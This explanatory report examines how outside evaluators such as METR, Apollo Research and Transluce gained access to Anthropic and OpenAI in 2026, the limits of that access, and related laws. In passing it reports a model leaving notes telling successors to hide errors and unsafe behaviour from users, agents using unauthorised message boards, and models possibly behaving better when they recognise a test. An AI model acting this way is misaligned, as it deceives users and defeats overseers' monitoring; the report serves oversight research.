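On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI progress. The Hugging Face breach and the growing use of AI to build the next generation of AI had persuaded him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that leading developers give outside evaluators ongoing access, that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access immediately, without waiting for its rivals. Days later, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

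Amodei wanted each company to give a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access", and named METR as a suitable organisation. The team would check whether the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help judge the alignment of training methods as well as finished models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that such evaluators could check a company's claims "at the level of nuts and bolts". METR's earlier visitors to Anthropic had stayed for a few weeks, with a single task. A team that stays on can watch the company make decisions and later compare what managers promised with what they did.

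Amodei also saw embedded evaluators as a remedy for distrust between developers. Companies that agree to slow down need to know that their rivals are slowing down too, and he considered evaluators the key to verifying this. Verification would require evaluators at every company in the agreement, but Anthropic was opening up alone. In the two-company game, that is a losing move unless openness brings a reward, which Amodei thinks it does. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. His evidence is his own hiring experience, though Altman's quick promise fits the pattern. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had investors to reassure.

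### Faculty and the objection to business partners

Later in September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead the work. It would test models, try to make them misbehave and assess whether they acted as intended. Anthropic had not yet settled what Faculty could see or how it would report its findings.

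Accenture was already Anthropic's business partner. Tom's Guide reports that the two companies run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. It also reports that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation work directly, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Accenture therefore stands to gain when Anthropic's products sell well, and a harsh report could hurt its own business, a position similar to Arthur Andersen's at Enron.

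The choice also fits poorly with Anthropic's own criteria. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company wants evaluators to have deep expertise, access that extends to training and safeguards, freedom to publish, and independence, meaning no shareholdings and no financial or operational dependence. Accenture is large enough that it may not depend on any one client, but it has more to lose from offending Anthropic than a non-profit that takes no money from the company.

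In the same month, a group of evaluators published an open letter setting out minimum conditions for their work. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI. The signatories wanted evaluators to control their own findings, have broad access to the companies and be protected from retaliation. They also argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a condition that Accenture could not meet.

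Protection from retaliation is harder to secure than the other conditions because a company can punish an evaluator by choosing another one next time. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", even if no one says so.

### Negotiations over control

Amodei wrote in September that evaluators should be free to publish their key findings "without editorial control". In October Reuters reported, in an article carried by The Indian Express, that Anthropic and OpenAI had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its two sources, unnamed people familiar with the talks, said both companies were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October. One of them said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on by 8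 October.

The companies feared that embedded evaluators would carry trade secrets to a rival. According to one source, two precautions under discussion were to have company employees watch the evaluators as they worked and to bar anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

Observers would make it harder to copy a secret, but also harder to learn anything the company did not want known. An engineer who believes managers are playing down a problem is unlikely to say so in front of a colleague whose job is to watch the conversation. The ban on working at two companies is easier to defend if it applies only to individuals. If it applied to whole organisations, METR could not have staff inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and nobody could tell each company that the other was keeping its promises.

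Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said it had told evaluators it had worked with before that they controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while they established a working relationship. Anthropic thus confirmed part of the story, because a right to approve a report is editorial control. Reuters had also seen a contract that barred evaluators from publishing a company's confidential information without its consent. Such clauses are common in business, but much of the evidence about a model's risk is confidential.

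On 14 October METR published its own proposals, for private staff interviews, prompt publication and openness about redactions and limits on access.

### The terms of 15 October

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day. It gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and about the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment teams had. Anthropic also encouraged its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks.

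Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remained off limits, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. METR may publish its findings on risks, incidents and the company's practices, and Anthropic cannot veto publication. Anthropic can require redactions, but only in narrow categories that it defined in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

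These terms largely meet METR's request for openness about redactions but go less far on its other proposals. Staff are encouraged to talk, but CNA's account mentions no guarantee that they can do so in private, and no deadline for publication. Without a deadline, a company that has no veto can still delay an awkward report by taking weeks to decide on its redactions.

Excluding model architecture limits what METR can assess. In the early 2026 pilot, METR needed this information to judge whether models could reason at length without a written chain of thought. A future design might allow long hidden reasoning, and an embedded team that cannot see the architecture might not learn of the change. Clubic reports that Anthropic withholds this information because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but generally tries to share it, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.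 Anthropic would therefore decide whether METR needed the information.

Anthropic also had the six evaluators sign binding agreements to reduce the risk of leaks, and even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. Anthropic had some reason to be careful, because METR had disclosed on 31 August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believed that the attackers had not reached any sensitive information.

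### Three tiers of evaluator

The agreement with METR was the most generous of three kinds that Anthropic was developing.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluators named by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Information for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| 2 | More information | Without approval, subject to redactions that the evaluator may publicly dispute | None |
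| 3 | Roughly that of an employee | Similar to tier 2 | METR |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. It had published a pilot review of the previous report, and Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the new one. Anthropic was also in talks with Hugging Face. It said all its partnerships except the one with METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Faculty, the first evaluator Anthropic had called "embedded", therefore had fewer rights than METR.

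Anthropic requires its approval for new evaluators' reports on the grounds that they are still learning how its models operate. An inexperienced evaluator can misread a test and alarm people for nothing, but Anthropic could correct such mistakes by commenting on a draft, without the power to block it. An evaluator in the lowest tier also depends on Anthropic for both permission to publish and promotion to a higher tier. SecureBio therefore has a reason to avoid offending the company when the public knows least about SecureBio's judgement.

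### Who pays METR and who could end the arrangement

Anthropic does not pay METR. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR relies on donations from individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. METR would therefore not lose income if it lost its access to Anthropic.

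CNA's account of the October terms mentions no fixed period, notice requirement or rule on who may end the arrangement. Anthropic made the commitment voluntarily, so it could presumably withdraw it, and METR could presumably leave. Amodei has called for permanent embedded evaluators, and in November proposed that legislation provide for them. Until such a law exists, the main restraint on Anthropic is the embarrassment of ending the arrangement. That restraint is stronger than it was in METR's pilot, with its silent exit, because Anthropic announced this team publicly and reporters would notice if it disappeared.

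### METR's published judgements of Anthropic

METR's earlier reports on Anthropic provide some evidence of how it behaves when it disagrees with the company. METR's own list of publications gives these dates:

| Date | What METR examined | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | Pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude models | Before the pledge |
| 12 March 2026 | Sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 | Before the pledge |
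| 26 March 2026 | Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents | Before the pledge |
| 8 May 2026 | Section on automated research in the February risk report | Before the pledge |
| 22 September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, before its release | Between the pledge and the terms |
| 20 October 2026 | Section on misalignment in the August risk report | Five days after the terms |
| 5 November 2026 | Section on automated research in the August risk report | After the terms, as part of an assessment that began in August |
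| 5 November 2026 | How far AI had sped up Anthropic's research | After the terms, but METR started work in August |

Anthropic wrote the risk reports, and METR reviewed its reasoning. For the 2025 pilot, METR had the results of Anthropic's ability and alignment tests and information about its safeguards. Most of this also appeared in the public version. METR had also measured for itself the length of task that several Claude models could complete. An automated summary, PulseAugur's *METR finds Anthropic's Claude Opus sabotage risk low but urges deeper analysis*, reports that in March 2026 METR agreed that the risk of sabotage was low but warned that the model might behave better when it recognised a test, in which case Anthropic's checks could have missed misbehaviour. Later that month, METR described several new weaknesses that its researcher had found in Anthropic's monitoring.

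METR made its sharpest criticism on 8 May, when it reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger that AI would automate AI research. METR (2026) concluded that the section did not adequately support its own conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model. METR objected to the sample size, the wording and coarseness of the questions, and the known difficulty of getting accurate answers to such surveys. It thought the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It also found that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of the work.

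METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* accounts for changes Anthropic expected to make to the report and reaches the same verdict. METR criticized Anthropic's argument, but it did not find that the model, Claude Opus 4.6, was dangerous, and it did not assess the more capable Claude Mythos Preview. Still, METR had publicly found that Anthropic failed to make its case on a major risk, and five months later the company gave METR more access than any other evaluator. This counts against the fear that one bad review would end the relationship, though a single example cannot show that Anthropic would tolerate all criticism.

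METR had less independence when it tested Claude Opus 5.5. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text. METR assessed the model's ability to speed up AI research but not its alignment.

### The November assessment

METR's most revealing work on Anthropic began before the embedded arrangement and was separate from it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that from 12 August to 29 October METR had access to data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also attributed, with great uncertainty, roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI.

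Inside access changed the estimate only modestly. Anthropic had published an estimated acceleration of 1.7 times with its Haiku 5.5 model. METR used the company's own index of test scores but included newer, unreleased models, and arrived at 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that includes the earlier figure. The unreleased models were more useful for judging whether the acceleration was lasting. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone who saw only the public models could reasonably have taken the rise for a single jump, and that the newer scores ruled this out.

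In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR called this very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and one person's faster work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. The finding that people still directed most of the research, with AI mainly assisting them, supports METR's objection in May. If AI had roughly doubled the pace of progress, as estimated, it had done so without automating the whole process.

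In its accompanying review of the August risk report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Ajeya Cotra, who was not on the assessment team, went further. Based on her reading of her colleagues' findings and Anthropic's safety policy, it appeared to her that the company had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

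Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His agreement is weak evidence of how Anthropic takes unwelcome news, because some investors would welcome news that a company's products were improving twice as fast. The disagreement over the warning threshold is a better test of METR's independence, since a company that has crossed its own threshold may face pressure to slow down or take new precautions.

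The public saw much less than METR did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. METR added a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. In the pilot and the Hugging Face investigation, by contrast, METR had told readers that the companies removed nothing important except where noted. METR saw no sign of major obstacles to further progress over the next 12 months, but it lacked confidence in this finding because its understanding had changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the possible obstacles, so other researchers could not help resolve the doubt.

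ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes McCandlish's defence of the redactions. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. The safety argument is consistent with Amodei's call to slow down, but it also favours the company's commercial interest. Readers who cannot see the evidence cannot separate the safety reason from the commercial one.

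Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment, but it can require the embedded team to remove only material in the agreed categories. How much this limits Anthropic depends on how broad those categories are. Clubic reports that Anthropic regards details of training and computing power as trade secrets. If one of the categories covers these details, Anthropic could require the embedded team to remove much of the same evidence from a report on the same subject.

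METR has the right to say publicly that it considers a redaction excessive, but in some cases it could not give readers the facts they would need to decide who was right. It noted in November that some of the redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what it had agreed to withhold.

### Whether six people are enough

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic compares the arrangement with the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but Krell pointed out that banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expected six people with access like an employee's to spend most of their capacity keeping up with the paperwork that employees produce, and to leave some of it unread. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomed the arrangement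 without this reservation and hoped that other developers would copy it.

Krell is right about the volume. In a 40-hour week, six people who did nothing but read at 250 words a minute would get through fewer than five million tokens. A single transcript in the Hugging Face investigation could be longer than that. The embedded team can give the reading to AI, as the Hugging Face investigators did, but on Anthropic's systems that AI would most likely be Claude, so a model would again be judging copies of itself.

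A small team can still learn a lot if it chooses its own samples. Suppose 1 per cent of Anthropic's internal agent sessions break one of the company's safety rules. A team that checks 300 random sessions and recognises every violation it sees has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). If only one session in 10,000 breaks the rule, the chance falls to about 3 per cent. Six people can therefore discover whether a precaution routinely fails, but they could easily miss a rare failure that might do great harm. Even finding routine failures requires them to draw the sample themselves from complete records, which the Hugging Face investigators could not do.

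The team also has a wide remit. Embedded evaluators are supposed to cover the company's safety practices, its incidents, and the alignment of its models and training methods, while those models keep changing. METR spent 11 weeks on just one question, how much AI had accelerated Anthropic's research, and its estimate still ranged from 1.3 to 3 times.

Krell wanted Anthropic to expand the team as its models become more capable. Hiring may be a bigger obstacle than money. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said the organisation struggles to hire enough researchers despite the funds it has raised. Every other developer that admits embedded evaluators will need people with the same skills, and a ban on working at two companies at once would increase the number needed. Large consulting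 firms such as Accenture could probably supply more staff, but they are also the evaluators most likely to have other business with the companies they examine.

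## OpenAI's embedded assessors: access set task by task

On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman said that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in opening itself to outside evaluators. He promised them "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Two months later OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, which it calls assessors, and gave each the access its task required. Each agreement specifies a question and lists what the assessor may see to answer it, whereas Anthropic's agreement with METR starts from what a risk employee can see and lists exceptions.

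OpenAI had begun to set out this approach within ten days of the pledge. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes a document by Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside safety experts. Ahmad wanted assessors to examine safety claims, which are specific statements about a model that can be tested against evidence. A safety case combines several such claims into an argument that the company is managing an activity's risks adequately. Assessors would each examine the parts of a safety case that matched their expertise. They might check whether staff had followed the case's conditions, or whether a training method rewarded deception.

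An assessor with a precise claim to test knows what would refute it, and the company knows which records to provide. But OpenAI writes its own safety cases, so if nobody at the company has thought of a danger, no claim covers it, and an assessor working through the claims may miss it. An evaluator with an employee's access might find it in a document unrelated to the original question.

### The four agreements of 16 November

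OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company presented them partly as a way to meet its commitments under the September White House accord. thezvi noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
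| **Question** | Could models secretly work against their developer, and would OpenAI notice? | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did its tests miss? | How well do OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour? | What do a model's internals reveal about problems during training? |
| **Team and duration** | Six people for four months | First phase covers one training run | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, for six weeks from early December | Interpretability researchers, who study models' internal activity |
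| **Material** | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems, approved staff | Checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, monitoring records | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected tests, transcripts, safety case documents | Model internals, which Goodfire analyses with its own software |
| **Main audience** | The public, through two reports | OpenAI and the public | OpenAI, its board's safety committee and the public | OpenAI's researchers |
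| **Publication** | Own conclusions, after redaction | Findings, after redaction | Own report, after redaction, covering released models only | Lessons and findings as the work proceeds |

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, published on 29 September 2026, argued that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It concluded that evaluators needed access equivalent to an employee's. Seven weeks later, Apollo accepted narrower access. It could observe training early, as it had asked, but only for the claims, models and periods in its agreement.

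Apollo will investigate what it calls subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its own alignment, that of its successors, or the controls on either. OpenAI has reason to worry about this. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the company found that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training that advised future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Apollo will test four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that demanding tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. The third claim is the hardest to establish, because Apollo would need to know that the records of internal use, which OpenAI holds, were complete.

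METR has more freedom within its task. It can set its own priorities, choose its own searches and experiments, and change them as it learns more. OpenAI agreed to let it study the largest reinforcement learning run to date, a choice that leaves the company little room to pick a run it already knew to be well behaved. The first phase covers that run alone, however. METR would see behaviour such as the agents' earlier use of unauthorised message boards only if it also occurred in that run. OpenAI has also agreed in principle to a second METR assessment, of its monitoring systems. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) found a footnote in which the company acknowledged that METR's scope would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

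Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, has been the most open about its terms. It states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It will examine at least one model that only OpenAI's staff can use, but it is allowed to publish results only about released models. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an unreleased prototype. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed deception in an unreleased model, the board's safety committee would learn of it from the unredacted report, but the public would not.

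The six weeks contain about 30 working days, minus the Christmas and New Year holidays, which is still more than the European code's 20 business days.

Goodfire's work is closer to technical help than to an audit. It will monitor training runs, find the causes of unwanted behaviour and help correct it. Its agreement is the only one of the four built around white-box access, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI's description of the work doesn't include a team size or end date. thezvi thought it looked much like contract work, though he welcomed the help. Goodfire may well make the models safer, but the other three assessors' work will be more useful to readers who want an outside verdict on OpenAI.

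### The rules that apply to all four

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out common protocols for scope, the working environment, disputes, talks with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. The individual agreements show how some of these protocols work in practice.

Assessors and OpenAI agree on a scope and can revise it. Apollo's agreement lets OpenAI withhold information if providing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable. The intellectual property exception is broad, since it could cover nearly everything about how a company trains its models. Transluce can ask for more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. This gives OpenAI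 a reason to grant requests, although readers will often have to guess what any withheld material contained.

Assessors work on OpenAI's premises. In Transluce's case, OpenAI supplies the devices, workspace and computing power but pays no fee. Working on-site makes it easier for OpenAI to share its most sensitive material, because raw chains of thought and unreleased models never leave its systems. OpenAI can presumably also see which files an assessor opens on its devices. That would discourage theft, but it would also show the company early on what the assessor was investigating.

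OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Any company would want to check people before showing them unreleased models, but OpenAI could also use this power to keep out a researcher with a record of awkward findings.

**Disputes.** If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first raises the matter with its contact at the company. It can then go to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly. This process would help if a middle manager were blocking a reasonable request. It offers less protection if the whole company would prefer to keep something quiet, because the final decision stays within the OpenAI organisation. If the dispute isn't resolved, Transluce can still tell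 the public that the restrictions affected its conclusions.

Assessors disclose conflicts of interest, and the protocols provide for cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period is generally a wait before a person may take a new post or assignment that could create a conflict. It can protect the developer's secrets while they are fresh by delaying an assessor's move to a rival. It can also protect the assessment by delaying a move to the developer itself, since someone who hopes for a job there next month may hesitate to write a harsh report. But few people can do this work, and long waits would make each of them available to fewer companies.

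Goodfire shows why disclosure matters. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it also has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI if it might receive another such offer. Readers should know about that incentive when they assess Goodfire's findings.

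By mid-November METR had agreements with both OpenAI and Anthropic, so any ban on working at two developers at once must apply to individuals, not whole organisations.

OpenAI's September principles would give a developer time to fix a problem before an assessor publishes it. Security researchers follow a similar practice, because publishing a flaw before it is fixed helps attackers. That is a good reason to delay a finding that, for example, a certain kind of request defeats a safeguard, but a much weaker reason to delay a finding that managers ignored their own policy, which attackers can't use. Delaying both kinds of finding protects the company's reputation as well as its systems, and a report loses much of its value if it appears after the next model has replaced the one it describes.

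### When an unapproved employee talks to Apollo

OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. A hypothetical case shows how the rules would work if someone OpenAI had not chosen had important information.

Suppose an engineer who is not on the approved list tells an Apollo researcher in a corridor that one of OpenAI's monitoring systems was off for two weeks in the autumn. This would bear directly on Apollo's third claim, because a lack of recorded subversion is little evidence that none occurred if the monitoring was off.

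NPR reports that when an employee without prior approval approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. The researcher therefore cannot ask the engineer for details right away, and OpenAI would probably learn who the engineer was. OpenAI could then decline the conversation or allow it, since assessors may ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

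Even if the conversation goes ahead, Apollo cannot publish what it hears. It needs either an attestation from OpenAI or its own evidence. It might look for a two-week gap in the monitoring records, but only if those weeks fall within the period its agreement covers. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report this and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions.

| What happens | What the public learns |
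|---|---|
| OpenAI does not allow the conversation | At most, that limits on contact with staff restricted Apollo's work |
| OpenAI attests that the system was off | The fact, on OpenAI's formal word |
| OpenAI declines, but Apollo finds the gap in the records | The fact, as Apollo's own finding, perhaps without the records that prove it |
| OpenAI declines, and the records do not settle the matter | That OpenAI refused an attestation and how this weakens Apollo's conclusion, but not what the engineer said |

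The right to report a refusal gives Apollo some bargaining power, because OpenAI may prefer confirming a minor embarrassment to letting readers imagine a major one. However, a refusal is weaker evidence for the allegation than it may seem, because OpenAI cannot attest to something false and would also have to refuse if the engineer were mistaken.

Suppose Apollo gives the engineer a 60 per cent chance of being right, and expects OpenAI to confirm half of all true but embarrassing claims. The chance that the claim is true and OpenAI refuses to confirm it is then 30 per cent (0.6 × 0.5), and the chance that the claim is false and OpenAI refuses is 40 per cent. After a refusal, the chance that the engineer was right falls from 60 to about 43 per cent (0.3 ÷ 0.7). These numbers are illustrative, but under any rule that stops OpenAI from confirming falsehoods, a refusal alone cannot make the allegation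 more likely, so Apollo needs the records.

OpenAI has reasons to want such a rule. Employees repeat rumours, misunderstand projects outside their own and sometimes hold grudges, and a published report that relied on one casual remark could be damaging and wrong. A requirement to verify the remark before publication would deal with that problem, whereas the requirement to involve OpenAI before the conversation tells the company who is talking.

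### The dismissals of October

An OpenAI engineer in that position would have known that around the start of October the company had dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them linked their dismissal to their contact with outside evaluators.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his statement that the company told him, only verbally and without details, that it was dismissing him for the way he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed OpenAI really fired him because he had spent months warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

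KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports a similar account from Balesni, who wrote that OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang, by contrast, wrote that OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She wrote that she had once needed the access for her work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it.

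OpenAI denied that it had punished anyone for raising safety concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes the company's research leaders, who wrote that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. They also described a breach of trust that went beyond what the three had disclosed in an open letter. The company told NPR that each had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It did not publish the evidence, saying that it generally keeps employment matters private. METR declined to comment.

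The public record does not show who is right, and the two accounts are partly compatible. OpenAI said the mishandling went *beyond* work with an evaluation group, so that work may still have been part of its case. Someone whose job is to talk to investigators can still tell them more than the company has authorised, especially if nobody has written down the limit.

For the assessors, what remaining staff believe about the dismissals may matter as much as what happened. The three warned that their dismissals were discouraging former colleagues from speaking openly. Even an employee who accepts OpenAI's account can conclude that contact with outsiders is risky, and so be more careful than the rules require. A list of approved contacts could reassure the people on it, though not other employees, because an engineer whom OpenAI has told to answer Apollo's questions has permission to do so. The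 list would help most if OpenAI also stated in writing what approved staff may say and promised not to discipline anyone who stays within those limits.

The three also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR, but it did not. The research leaders promised in their note that contracts with assessors were nearly ready, and METR was one of the four assessors in November.

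### Critics of the terms and OpenAI's reply

Korbak was one of the first to object when those contracts appeared. He wrote that embedded auditing would work only if auditors got employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job", and that OpenAI was quietly retreating from Altman's promise. Korbak had a grievance against the company, but others without one agreed with him on the facts. Transluce had itself rejected the comparison with an employee. thezvi praised the choice of assessors and noted that no one had forced OpenAI to admit them, but concluded that the agreements did not meet Altman's promise.

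Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that the assessors' scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She valued conversations with staff because they reveal what outsiders have failed to ask about.

Assessors could also use messages between staff to check what the company tells them, since people wrote those messages at the time and for one another. The outsiders in the Hugging Face investigation did something similar when they compared the transcripts from OpenAI with the agents' message board and discovered how much evidence they lacked. An assessor who reads that a safeguard worked throughout October could search staff messages for complaints that it had failed. But those messages also contain personal matters, legal advice and product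 plans, often in the same conversation, so giving assessors partial access is much harder than with a folder of test results. A developer could instead let assessors submit search terms and have someone outside the project remove private material from the results, though assessors would then miss some of the chance discoveries that Von Arx wants.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations. It expected its relationships with assessors to deepen, and said it would share what it learned to help establish good practice. It also said assessors could ask to meet employees outside the approved list and could obtain formal statements about things they had learned informally. Ahmad defended the access, saying it was deep where it mattered most and covered some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

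Her point has some merit. OpenAI says its programme includes access to source code, checkpoints and training data, while Anthropic's broader agreement with METR excludes model architecture. An assessor trying to find out when a model began to deceive its users would learn more from a series of checkpoints than from attending meetings. Task-by-task access can therefore work very well for the assigned task. Its weakness is that the assessor must ask OpenAI for permission to follow evidence that leads outside that task.

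The appeal to missing standards is less persuasive. At least one guide to the conditions evaluators need was available, the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard, which Transluce will use to document its working conditions. OpenAI could also have copied the terms Anthropic had announced with METR a month earlier, and Altman didn't need an industry standard to know what his own employees could see.

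The narrow scope also limits how much the agreements can reassure competing developers about each other. METR now works with two rivals and could in principle provide that reassurance. But its first task at OpenAI is to study misbehaviour in one training run, which would not reveal whether the company was secretly conducting another.

Apollo's pilot drew new criticism on 4 December. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Nightingale researchers thought the restrictions could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. Apollo could still disclose that outcome. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement, and Apollo's reports will list the questions it could not assess.

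OpenAI and Transluce have agreed that they intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access than the six-week pilot allows, but they have not settled the details. The assessment would be an early test of OpenAI's promise of deeper access.

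## Laws and accords: when outsiders have a right of access

METR, Apollo Research and the other evaluators had access to Anthropic and OpenAI because the companies allowed it. A law can take that decision away from a company by creating an audit duty, which requires a developer to hire an outside auditor and show that auditor its records, or a right to enter, which lets an authority send in people it chooses. The difference matters most when a company wants to avoid a particular evaluator, because it can hire a different one under an audit duty but has no choice when the authority picks.

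The table compares the main legal instruments as they stood at the start of December 2026. The FRONTIER Act was still a bill before the US Congress, and companies could choose whether to sign the European code.

| Instrument | Who may enter | Who chooses them | What they may see | What the public gets | What refusal costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission staff or outside experts | The Commission | Documents and the model, including source code | No guaranteed report | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
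| EU code of practice | Independent evaluators | The developer | Models, including versions with few safeguards | Summaries where necessary | No fine for declining to sign |
| Illinois SB 315 | An auditor, from 2028 | The developer | "Reasonably necessary" materials, unredacted | A summary and a redacted report | A breach of state law |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | An auditor | The developer | Materials, records, staff and systems | A summary and a redacted report | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
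| FRONTIER Act, continuing assessment | A government-licensed verifier | The developer, from those with a licence | The same, on request | Less certain, as reports go first to the government and the developer | Up to $1 million per violation per day |

### Europe's power to examine a model

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that put general-purpose AI models on the European market, wherever they are based. Under Article 91, the European Commission can demand a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to check that the developer is obeying the Act. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model if that information is insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a risk that could affect the whole EU.

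The Commission may appoint outside experts for this work. They must be independent of every AI provider, not only the one under examination, so they would also be neutral. The Commission can request access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means". The article expressly includes source code and doesn't mention model weights, though its wording seems broad enough to cover white-box access.

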